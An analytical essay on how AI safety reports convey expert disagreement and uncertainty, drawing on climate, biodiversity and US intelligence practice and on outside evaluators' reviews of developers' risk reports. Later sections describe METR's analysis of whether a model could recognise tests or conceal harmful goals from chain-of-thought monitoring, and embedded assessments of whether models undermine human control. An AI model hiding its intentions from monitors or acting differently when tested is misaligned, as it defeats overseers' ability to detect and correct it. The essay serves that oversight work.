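Most of these wordings fall into four types. None shows how many experts hold each view, but they differ in what else a reader can learn from them.

| Type of wording | Example | Who holds each view? | Why do they differ? | What would change their minds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some think, others think | "Some consider it implausible, some consider it likely to occur" | Only through the references | Sometimes | No |
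| Disagreement traced to an assumption | Experts disagree about AI progress "because of different views on the promise of further 'scaling'" | No | Yes | Yes, if someone can test the assumption |
| Range of scenarios | Advances "could be anything from slow to extremely rapid" | No | No | Only if the writers name the signs of each scenario |
| Statement that evidence is lacking | "there is still insufficient evidence to reliably determine" whether today's trends lead to loss of control | No | No | Partly, since it names the missing evidence |

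"Some think, others think" is the easiest type of wording to write and the least informative. It would be equally true of a panel split 19 to one and a panel split evenly. References help a little, because readers can look up who argues what. Bengio and colleagues, for example, cite six works for the view that extreme outcomes such as human extinction are plausible and four for the opposite view. But the number of works doesn't show how many experts hold each view, because a single statement can have hundreds of signatories. In 2024 Bengio mentioned one such statement, in which several hundred AI researchers called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but pointed out that it did not explicitly refer to loss of control.

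Tracing a disagreement to an assumption works well if the assumption is specific. In January 2025, experts disagreed about whether scaling, which means training models with ever more computing power and data, would overcome the models' limitations. The UK government's edition names some of these limitations, including unreliability on long computer tasks, which people could check. A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes.

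This appears to support the believers in scaling only in part. Bengio and colleagues add that improvements increasingly came from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as letting it do more computation before it answers. That gives some support to people who doubted that bigger training runs would be enough on their own. Because the report had named a specific assumption, the two sides could find out that they had been arguing about two separate assumptions.

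A range of scenarios can leave it unclear whether the experts disagree or are all uncertain. "Anything from slow to extremely rapid" also rules out almost nothing. A range becomes useful when a report links parts of it to consequences, as the January 2025 report did with extremely rapid progress and loss of control.

The statement that evidence is lacking is appealing because everybody can agree with it, just as all 20 experts could agree that researchers should test Technique T on more capable models.

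It would not take much space to do better. Suppose the panel on Technique T wrote:

"Eight of 20 members give T an 80% chance of working, because they expect the results on current models to carry over. Seven give it a 20% chance, because they expect more capable models to behave differently when they recognise a test. Five give it a 50% chance. Members of both larger groups say that results from a test the model could not recognise would change their estimates."

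A reader would then know nearly everything the four types leave out, except the members' names and the reasoning of the five in the middle. The passage is about 70 words long. The difficulty is that somebody has to ask the experts for their reasons, and what would change their minds, before drafting starts.

### "Significant debate" over interpretability

A vague sentence about disagreement can leave out a lot, as the example of interpretability shows. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings, usually to explain why it produces a particular output. If it worked well enough, evaluators could judge a model by more than its behaviour in tests, which is a weak guide when models can recognise the tests.

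In all three editions, Bengio and colleagues were sceptical about how useful interpretability research was at the time. In 2024 they wrote that the detailed study of models' inner mechanisms "has not yet been useful and competitive" with other ways of analysing models in practice. In January 2025 they called techniques for explaining a model's outputs "severely limited" but saw some progress. In 2026 they warned that such techniques rely on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. They also described a proof of concept suggesting that tools for analysing a language model's internal computation could help evaluators find harmful behaviour.

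They then summed up by reporting "significant debate among experts over the promise" of interpretability and formal verification. A reader can't tell from this who is debating, how they are divided or what evidence would settle it. The sentence also groups two very different methods, and an expert could see promise in one but not the other. Formal verification means constructing a mathematical proof that a model meets certain safety conditions, and nobody can yet do this for large models. It is also unclear whether the promise of interpretability is a complete explanation of a model, a useful warning system or proof that a model is safe.

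Some of the missing detail was already public. In March 2025, Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had published a disappointing result from their work on sparse autoencoders, tools meant to split a model's internal activity into separate concepts that people can recognise. They tested whether these tools helped detect harmful intent in users' requests, including types of request missing from the training examples. A linear probe, a much simpler tool, did better. It also reads the model's internal activity, but it is trained only to tell two categories apart and isn't meant to explain how the model works. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

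Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic began analysing its models' internals to study their "intent" and their situational awareness, which includes the ability to recognise a test. They add that such interpretability methods are uncommon, are not known to be competitive with other ways of evaluating a model, and have "seen little use to date in production systems".

The two companies were studying models' internals for different purposes, so these examples aren't enough to judge the whole field, and neither proves that a model is safe. But they are more informative than the phrase "significant debate". The Google DeepMind team found that, on one practical task, an ambitious tool for explaining a model did worse than a simpler reading of the same internal activity. An expert could therefore doubt that full explanations will arrive soon and still expect to learn something useful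 from a model's internals.

Experts could still disagree. Some researchers may think a full explanation is worth pursuing for decades, which is mainly a question for research funders. A regulator has more reason to care whether a monitor that works on today's models will work on the next generation. Experts could say in advance what would persuade them. For example, researchers could train a known fault into a new model and see whether a monitor detects it without being given information about the fault.

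The Google DeepMind team had been working on sparse autoencoders itself, so it also had a reason to overstate how well they worked. This makes its disappointing result more convincing than a success would have been. Readers can only make that kind of judgement if a report names the experts, which the phrase "significant debate among experts" does not do.

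## Would graded confidence words make the disagreement clearer?

Phrases like "significant debate" are vague partly because nobody has defined them. Climate scientists, biodiversity researchers and US intelligence analysts have tried to solve this problem with calibrated language, words whose meanings are fixed and published.

Their systems separate likelihood from confidence, which are easy to confuse. Likelihood is how probable an outcome is, while confidence is how well evidence and expert agreement support a judgement, whatever likelihood it states. A scientist can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. If a magician supplies the coin, the scientist might still say 50%, but with much less confidence.

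### Rating the evidence and the agreement

The climate panel's authors follow rules that Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues set out in their *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010). Authors first rate the evidence for a finding as "limited", "medium" or "robust", based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They rate agreement separately, as "low", "medium" or "high". This gives nine combinations, such as "robust evidence, medium agreement".

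Authors can then combine the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. Confidence should rise with evidence and agreement, but there is no formula, so different teams may assign different levels to the same combination. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should publish those two ratings without a confidence level. They should present findings with low or very low confidence only for areas of major concern, and explain why they included them.

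Merging the ratings for evidence and agreement into one confidence level loses information. Suppose all 20 experts on the Technique T panel think T will work on the next generation of models, but they have only two small studies. That would be limited evidence with high agreement. If they instead had 40 good studies and were split, that would be robust evidence with low agreement. Mastrandrea and colleagues allow authors to assign a confidence level in both cases, and both could be rated "low". A government that read only "low confidence" wouldn't know whether to pay for more studies or find out what the experts disagreed about.

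The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services, or IPBES, avoids this problem by giving each case its own name. Its 2018 guide for authors has four main confidence terms:

| | Low agreement | High agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Much evidence | Unresolved | Well established |
| Little evidence | Inconclusive | Established but incomplete |

Authors can upgrade the strongest well-established findings to "very well established" or "virtually certain". The panel with two small studies would call its finding "established but incomplete", while the split panel with forty studies would call it "unresolved". A reader who saw "unresolved" would know that plenty of research hadn't settled the matter. In its assessment of pollinators, for example, the biodiversity panel used "unresolved" for the claim that managed honey bees and their escaped descendants had changed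 the pattern of visits to native plants.

But IPBES also advises authors to avoid the word. Where possible, they should reword findings "in terms of what is known rather than unknown", so that decision-makers can see what is established. An author who took this advice could write that T works on current models (well established) and say nothing about the next generation, which the government asked about. The climate panel's sea-level range had the same weakness when it left out rapid changes in the ice sheets. The same guide does tell authors to describe controversial views that matter to a policy debate, but this conflicts with the advice to focus on what is known.

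US intelligence agencies usually grade their confidence as high, moderate or low. *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Directive 203 from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires analysts to explain the basis for their confidence, such as the quantity and quality of their sources, their logic or their understanding of the topic. It doesn't list agreement among experts, so a "low confidence" judgement may not reflect disagreement among them.

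The directive also never defines the three levels. Analysts at the National Intelligence University (2024) described the result in a 2019 paper that the government released five years later. Most agencies agreed on the names of the levels but not on their criteria. All of them put most weight on source quality, and some also considered how many assumptions their analysts had made, how hard the question was or whether someone might be deceiving them. The agencies' analysts appeared to choose "moderate" by default in most of their reports.

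### Putting numbers on "likely"

Likelihood is easier to standardise, because a body can tie each word to a range of probabilities. The climate panel and the US agencies each use seven main terms, but they assign them different ranges.

| Climate panel's term | Probability | US intelligence term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |
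| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |

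The climate panel's ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". An author who writes "likely" may only mean that the evidence doesn't support a narrower range. The panel also allows a few extra terms, including "more likely than not" for anything above 50%. The US ranges don't overlap except at their boundaries, so every other probability has only one label.

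As a result, a 60% chance is "likely" to an intelligence analyst but not to a climate author. Members of an AI panel recruited from both fields could agree that an outcome is "likely" without noticing that they had different probabilities in mind.

The biodiversity panel, IPBES, uses the climate panel's seven likelihood terms and tells its authors not to use them casually. If they mean "likely" in the everyday sense, they should write "probably". This advice is sensible, but IPBES creates confusion by using "virtually certain" on two scales. The term means a probability above 99% on the likelihood scale, but it is also the top grade on the confidence scale, where it doesn't stand for a probability.

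The climate panel and the US agencies both restrict how authors combine likelihood with confidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues expect authors to state an event's likelihood only when they have high or very high confidence in it. They add that "about as likely as not" should never express a lack of knowledge. ODNI bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. This rule followed complaints from senior officials who found the mixture confusing.

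A panel that wrote "T is about as likely as not to work on the next generation of models (low confidence)" would therefore go against both sets of rules. A reader can't tell whether "about as likely as not" is an estimate of roughly 50% or a way of saying "we don't know".

### What the three systems would do with Technique T

The 20 experts on Technique T couldn't rate the evidence without taking a side in their dispute. Suppose they have forty good studies of T on current models and, inevitably, none on the next generation. The eight optimists would consider those studies robust evidence about the next generation too, while the seven sceptics would consider them barely relevant.

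In the climate panel's rules, Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to evaluate two findings separately when one depends on the other. The panel on T could likewise grade the results on current models separately from the claim that those results will carry over. Both camps could probably accept that there is little direct evidence for that claim, and they disagree about whether it is true.

| System | What the panel might publish | What a reader would not learn |
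|---|---|---|
| Climate panel | "T works on current models (robust evidence, high agreement). These results will carry over to the next generation (limited evidence, low agreement)." | How many experts hold each view, how far apart they are and why |
| Biodiversity panel | "T works on current models (well established). It will work on the next generation (unresolved)." | The same, and which step in the argument the experts dispute |
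| US intelligence | "There is a roughly even chance that T will work on the next generation. We have low confidence in this judgement because nobody has tested T on such models." | That 15 of the 20 experts reject the estimate |

The wording from the climate panel's system is the best of the three because it identifies the claim that divides the experts, and all 20 could sign it. It contains no likelihood word because no single word would fit all their views. On the panel's scale, eight experts consider success "likely", five "about as likely as not" and seven "unlikely".

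"Unresolved" does not fit T well. IPBES uses the term when multiple independent studies reach conclusions that do not agree, but the forty studies of T do agree, and the dispute is over what they imply. "Unresolved" is still defensible because IPBES counts agreement among experts as well as in the literature. An author who counted only direct evidence about the next generation would choose "inconclusive".

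A less prominent part of the same guide, its list of sources of low confidence, would help more. IPBES names four: imprecise words, inherently unpredictable systems, limits of methods and data, and differences in how people understand the world. Authors should name the source where it matters to a key finding. More research can raise confidence if the source is a lack of data, but not if the system is inherently unpredictable, and only sometimes if people start from different views of the world. For T, the panel could write that confidence is low because there is no data from more capable models. A government would then know that waiting for those models, or testing T on something closer to them, might settle the question.

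The US wording is the most misleading, because the average of the 20 estimates, 51.5%, falls in the "roughly even chance" range even though only five experts gave an answer in that range. But the directive contains two rules that the AI reports could use. ODNI asks analysts to identify, where appropriate, the developments that would change their judgement, and to explain how a major judgement differs from the one in their previous report. Under the second rule, the *International AI Safety Report* would have had to explain why it replaced "low-likelihood" with "modest-likelihood" in its description of expert views on loss of control.

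### How readers understand the words

Careful definitions only help if readers understand the words as intended. Budescu, Broomell and Por tested this in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009). They recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students, and showed each 13 sentences based on the climate panel's 2007 report. The volunteers estimated the probability that the report's authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values they could have meant.

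One group saw only the words. A second could open the panel's table of definitions at any time by clicking a button. A third saw the panel's official numerical range beside each word, within the sentence itself, and a fourth saw a narrower range in the same place.

When the sentences didn't include numbers, readers took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. The panel uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, but the median answer was 86%, and a quarter of the volunteers put it below 70%. Readers were further off at the low end, where the median answer was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", even though "very unlikely" is supposed to mean less than 10%.

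Access to the table of definitions made little difference. Across the four main terms, the share of volunteers' ranges that fell entirely within the official ones rose from 6% to about 14%. Printing numbers beside the words worked better, cutting the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. But the median estimate for "very unlikely" fell only to 17%, which means many volunteers answered above 10% even though the sentence in front of them gave the probability as below 10%.

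The study's design may have exaggerated the errors for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". To get enough sentences with these terms, the researchers rewrote four of the panel's statements. Three of the rewritten statements contained a double negative, such as the claim that heat waves are very unlikely not to become more frequent, and some volunteers may have misread them. Double negatives can't explain the results for "very likely", where the sentences were straightforward.

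A much larger study in 2014 found the same pattern. Budescu summarised it in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2016), a paper for a meeting of the climate panel. Budescu and three colleagues surveyed 25 samples of the public in 17 languages and collected almost 11,000 valid responses to eight of the panel's sentences. In every sample, readers took the statements to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. The study also compared defining the terms in a separate table with printing the numbers beside the words. The printed numbers brought readers closer to the official meanings, made the terms easier to tell apart and made their meanings more alike across languages. The last result is especially relevant to the United Nations panel, since many governments will read its findings in translation.

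The climate panel could also change its definitions to suit its readers. Ho, Budescu and colleagues report in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2017) that bodies that publish word scales have seldom tested them on anyone. The researchers calculated new boundaries for four of the terms from the everyday meanings American participants gave them, and checked these boundaries against the answers of Australian and British readers. About 40% of the answers matched the new definitions, compared with 26% for the climate panel's.

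Climate authors disagreed about whether this called for a change. Verma, Howgego and Padma, reporting for the science news site SciDev.Net, quoted two of them. Shreekant Gupta thought the panel should consider the 2014 study carefully. N. H. Ravindranath saw no need for a change, because policymakers from 195 countries had understood the existing terms and none had "raised any serious objection".

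Ravindranath has a point, since the experiments tested the general public, and officials who negotiate over a text for days may well understand it better. But a lack of objections is weak evidence that they understand it. Budescu and colleagues describe an "illusion of communication", in which people assume that everyone else understands a word as they do, so someone who has misread "very unlikely" has no reason to object.

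Budescu and colleagues suggest that verbal terms are attractive partly because they bridge disagreements among authors. One author may put the probability at 70% and another at 95%, and both can accept "likely". The researchers suspect that readers' interpretations of the word vary even more than the authors' estimates. They recommend printing a range with each term and adjusting its width to the evidence and the degree of consensus, so that one finding might be "likely (66–85%)" and another "likely (80–90%)". In their experiment, readers who saw narrower ranges gave narrower ranges themselves.

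For T, the full range would be 20–80%. A reader would at least see from its width that something is wrong, but couldn't tell whether the experts are split or all equally unsure.

### What the AI reports do at present

Bengio and colleagues do not define a fixed scale for words like "likely" in the executive summary or introduction of the 2026 Safety Report, where a policymaker would most need one. They use "likely" there in its everyday sense, writing that general-purpose AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", that the share of people using AI in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America is "likely" below 10%, and that risk management measures "will likely fail to prevent some AI-related incidents".

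The first of these is a forecast with no date, the second is a guess about the present, and the last is close to certain. On the climate panel's scale, all three would have a probability of at least 66%. Without a scale, a reader can't know whether the writers would put each of them that high, or some of them much higher.

The report does grade evidence informally. Bengio and colleagues write that there is now robust empirical evidence for some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, while the evidence for others relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. This is close to half of the climate panel's method, which also rates agreement. The 2026 edition adds forecasts of AI capabilities, made with the Forecasting Research Institute, and four scenarios for progress up to 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, ranging from stagnation to acceleration.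 These additions partly serve the purpose of a likelihood scale.

The United Nations panel doesn't seem to use a fixed scale either. When Tucker and colleagues complained that the panel had smoothed over disagreement, they asked it to adopt calibrated language. It still has time to do so before its first comprehensive report.

Neither body appears to have publicly explained why it doesn't use a scale. The closest thing to a set of reasons is in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), which Pouget, Dennis and colleagues wrote after Oxford University and the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, held a workshop for experts in AI and international relations. The paper isn't specifically about confidence words, but several of the difficulties it describes would affect any attempt to grade confidence in findings about AI.

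### Would a fixed scale suit AI?

Confidence grades are hard to apply to AI safety partly because the evidence changes so quickly and much of the research appears outside peer-reviewed journals. The climate panel typically takes five to seven years to produce a full report, whereas Pouget and colleagues describe scientific agreement and disagreement about AI as "in constant flux". If the 2026 Safety Report had stated with high confidence that AI agents could not do some task, a new model might have proved it wrong within months, and people might have kept quoting the grade.

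Ungraded sentences go out of date just as quickly as graded ones, and a grade can include a date. A reader who sees "High confidence, for models released before December 2025" knows to be more cautious about applying the judgement to later models. Authors can also follow the US practice of stating what would overturn the judgement.

The objection that nobody can check the grades is harder to answer. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 days can count how many were wet. An AI panel has no comparable set of outcomes for loss of control. If it calls loss of control before 2030 "very unlikely" and none occurs by then, the panel learns very little about its own judgement, because that outcome would be expected whether the true chance had been 9% or 0.1%.

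An AI panel could build a track record on nearer, more ordinary questions faster than the climate panel can, because it reports every year and new models arrive constantly. One such question is whether T meets its target on the next generation. If the AI panel called 50 such outcomes "likely" on the climate panel's scale, at least 33 should happen. If only 25 did, governments would know to give the word less weight in later reports. A bad record would be a useful warning, though a good one wouldn't prove that the AI panel could judge rare catastrophes well.

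The third objection is false precision, since a grade can make a weak judgement look as though somebody has measured it. Budescu notes that most people avoid exact numbers for this reason. The National Intelligence University paper reports the same criticism of confidence levels, which some critics think are borrowed from statistics and misapplied. The paper gives the example of the October 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which used confidence levels without explaining them and turned out to be badly wrong.

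For the gravest AI risks, though, the existing scales are too coarse. The lowest label on the climate panel's scale, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0% to 1%. A 0.9% chance of human extinction would get the same label as a one-in-a-billion chance, although most people would find the first horrifying and the second negligible. The US scale has no word for chances below 1%. Mastrandrea and colleagues also cite evidence that readers may interpret a likelihood word differently depending on how serious they think the consequences would be. A panel that wants to report a small chance of a catastrophe should probably give a number, or at least an order of magnitude, and say whose estimate it is.

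Grades may also lead to bargaining. Pouget and colleagues see a particular risk of political dilution when a report assigns likelihoods to future scenarios. That risk is smaller for the AI panels, which keep governments out of decisions on the final wording. Scientists can still bargain over grades, as they already can over adjectives, but a false claim of "high agreement" is easier to notice than a false claim of "broad consensus".

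The climate panel's authors have used the same framework since 2010. Critics found that they had applied it inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report and that the differences between its scales remained unclear, according to *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three of the panel's special reports. An AI panel of part-time members with a few months to write would probably do worse, at least at first. It could reduce these problems by grading only its main findings, as the climate and biodiversity panels do.

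On balance, an AI panel would gain most from the simplest part of the climate panel's system, the separate ratings for evidence and agreement. It could publish these without merging them into a confidence level, and keep likelihoods for questions whose answers will soon be known. Under the climate panel's rules, the chance of loss of control would probably get no confidence level, only "limited evidence, low agreement". A minister would still learn more from that than from "uncertain likelihood", because it shows that the evidence is thin and the experts are divided.

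The ratings wouldn't show how the experts are divided, but a panel that prepared them properly would have that information. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, so they suggest asking each author to write down an individual assessment before discussion starts. If the panel on T did this, it would have all 20 estimates on paper before anyone proposed a word to summarise them, and could print them beside the word.

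## How can a minority view be put on record, and does it matter?

A panel can show that it is split by printing every member's estimate, but members who reject the main finding may also want to explain why. Some bodies let them do this in the same document. For example, the 2024 rules for the *International AI Safety Report* allowed government nominees to object in a footnote or an appendix.

Only one nominee appears to have used this right. The interim edition of May 2024 has a short section of differing views near the end, with a single entry from Ireland's nominee. The nominee was concerned that the report's language could make humanity's outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, and that this might weaken the report's influence on policymakers. The nominee was objecting to the tone and didn't identify any finding as wrong. The full edition of January 2025 doesn't seem to have a similar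 section, and Bengio and colleagues list none in the contents of the 2026 edition.

A single dissent across three editions is surprisingly few for a panel of about 30 people, given that all three editions describe experts as divided over loss of control. The writers may have resolved most objections by changing the draft. But nominees also had little reason to record a dissent. The UK government offered them a footnote only once a near-final draft was ready, when an objector had probably already lost the argument. Some may also have worried that a signed dissent would look like their government's official position.

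By 2026 they had even less reason to dissent, because the disclaimer already meant they weren't endorsing the text. Yet in July 2025 the UK government still stated on its web page that dissenting views could be noted in the report. Anyone who relied on that page might take the lack of dissents in 2026 as agreement, which it probably isn't.

The rule covered only the nominees, so it also left out some of the people whose dissents would have been most interesting. The senior advisers to the 2026 edition include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who has argued that AI is better understood as a normal technology. Half a page from each on loss of control would probably have been more useful to a minister than another sentence about what "some experts" think.

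### A dissent that turned out to be right

US intelligence agencies have had much more practice at recording dissent. In October 2002 they produced a joint judgement, called a National Intelligence Estimate, on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research disagreed, and its dissent appeared among the key judgements at the front of the document.

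The bureau accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons, but it didn't think the evidence made a compelling case that Iraq had a comprehensive programme to get them. It refused to guess when Iraq might finish work that the bureau saw no sign of.

Much of the dispute concerned some high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA believed they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for bombs. The State Department's bureau agreed with technical experts at the Energy Department that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely to be for something else, and the bureau's best guess was artillery rockets.

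After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched for the weapons, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. The team also found that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. So the bureau was right about the nuclear programme. But it had not dissented from the judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which was also wrong, so its success doesn't show that it understood Iraq better in general.

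Few of the people who decided on the war seem to have paid much attention to the dissent. In July 2003 a senior White House official told reporters that President George W. Bush and the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had not read the footnotes. The *Washington Post* later reported that no more than six senators had read beyond the summary before the vote to authorise the war. Bob Graham, chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, did study the estimate. He voted against the war and later described the estimate's dissents as vigorous.

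The bureau also considered it highly dubious that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, but the agencies put this objection in an annex, far from the passage it disputed, which made it easier to miss. Three months later Bush repeated the uranium claim in the State of the Union address, attributing it to the British government.

The public had even less chance of understanding the dispute. In a shorter, unclassified version released the same month, the agencies wrote that most specialists thought the tubes were for centrifuges, while "some believe" they were for conventional weapons. Readers could not tell that the doubters included the government's own centrifuge experts. The AI reports use similar wording to describe disagreement about loss of control.

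### A split that readers could choose from

The US intelligence agencies have never agreed on how COVID-19 began. In August 2021 ODNI, the office that oversees them, published a summary of their views. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates joint assessments, favoured natural exposure to an infected animal, with low confidence. One agency favoured a laboratory accident, with moderate confidence. Three more could not choose between the two explanations.

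In some ways, ODNI's assessment was a model of how to report a split. Besides giving the count and the confidence levels, ODNI explained that the agencies differed largely in how they weighed intelligence reports and scientific papers. It also identified the missing evidence, such as samples and data from the earliest cases, and warned that getting it would probably require China's cooperation.

People could still easily quote one side alone. In February 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Energy Department had moved from undecided to favouring a laboratory accident. The headline described a lab leak as the most likely origin according to the department, but the department's low confidence was mentioned only in the article. Four agencies and the Council still favoured a natural origin. In January 2025 the CIA also began to favour a laboratory accident, again with low confidence.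 Three months later the White House replaced the government's COVID-19 information site with a page that presented a lab leak as the true origin.

Congress responded more constructively by unanimously passing a law in March 2023 that required ODNI to declassify what it knew about possible links between the pandemic and the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In the short report that followed, ODNI wrote that the FBI and the Energy Department favoured a laboratory accident as the explanation for different reasons, but it didn't give those reasons.

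That was an important omission. Two agencies that reach the same view from separate evidence strengthen each other's case, but the second adds very little if both rely on the same disputed report. A reader who knows only how many agencies hold each view can't tell whether they used separate evidence.

Most of the 2002 dissent never reached the public. In the COVID case, the public saw every position, and people with a strong opinion could find an agency that shared it. Nobody knows yet which agency was right, so it's impossible to say whether the minority got too much attention.

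### How an outside evaluator disagrees with a developer

Outside evaluators have published some of the most detailed disagreements in AI, usually about a single developer's claims. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with reviews by an internal team and by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

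METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is unusually precise about how far METR agreed. METR divided the argument into 16 claims and rated the reasoning, the information and its own agreement for nearly all of them. It agreed with 14 claims and mostly agreed with the other two. It also gave each of its objections a severity label:

| Label | Meaning | Number in the final review |
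|---|---|---|
| Minor | Very unlikely to change the main conclusion | 9 |
| Significant | Adds meaningful uncertainty about a claim, but doesn't affect the main conclusion | 3 |
| Critical | Likely to affect the main conclusion | 0 |

The main dispute was about whether a model could hide bad intentions. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks, so people or monitoring software should notice signs of any harmful plan in its chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers.

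METR mostly accepted this for complex tasks. But it pointed out that recognising a test, or keeping quiet about a bad goal, might be simple enough for a model to do without writing anything down. Training could also teach the model to leave such thoughts out. In that case, Anthropic's tests might show very little sign of a problem. METR still considered this unlikely, because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given little cause for alarm. The objection slightly reduced METR's confidence that the risk was low but did not change its conclusion.

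Anthropic also changed its report in response to METR's questions. It had initially told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its argument. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and Anthropic resolved many of them before publication. The final list understates how much the two organisations disagreed at first, but readers can see this because METR published both sets of numbers.

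METR wanted to compare Anthropic's answers with what employees believed, but had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power went into its models. Anthropic also reviewed the text before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement, but made no changes.

METR later became more critical. In May, METR (2026) published its view that part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, on the dangers of AI automating research, did not adequately support its conclusion. It released its original review and an updated one, and explained how they differ.

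METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) covers Anthropic's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning is meant to come before the danger. Publishing only an overall verdict of "agree" or "disagree" would have hidden one of them.

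### Who can cut the evidence

An evaluator may be free to publish its conclusion but not its reasons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. However, Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

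METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that this evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic had made relatively small redactions to its own risk report, and METR had found them reasonable.

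According to METR, much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might therefore draw a different conclusion from it, but they now have no way to examine it.

The redactions soon led to a dispute with a UK parliamentary committee on business and science, which asked for the full text. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". On the same day Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that a good reason not to publish material isn't necessarily a reason to withhold it from a committee that can read it in private. This seems right, although every additional reader slightly increases the risk of a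 leak.

In November, OpenAI made its own arrangements with four outside assessors, named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. OpenAI can ask assessors to redact material or delay publication.

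| Evaluator and developer | What the developer can do | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Redact any non-public information | That it made redactions, and whether findings depended on the missing material |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Request redactions of confidential information, and refuse to confirm what employees said | How the redactions affect its conclusions, and that OpenAI refused to confirm something |
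| Transluce at OpenAI | Request redactions of non-public information, and bar results about unreleased models | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about unreleased models may be the most serious restriction in the table. If Transluce found a problem only in a model OpenAI was using internally, the public would not learn about it from Transluce's report. The full findings will still go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the company's management would know.

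Apollo Research has a useful protection in that OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, calls the assessors credible but argues that their access falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

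Some earlier agreements required METR to submit its evaluation reports to developers for approval. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered several companies, and none of them had the right to approve the published report.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the evidence itself should be public because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. An accountant's signature on a company's books is reassuring because accountants largely agree on how to check them. AI evaluators have no such shared standards, and Cotra doubts that anyone can develop them while the field has to rely on opaque judgements.

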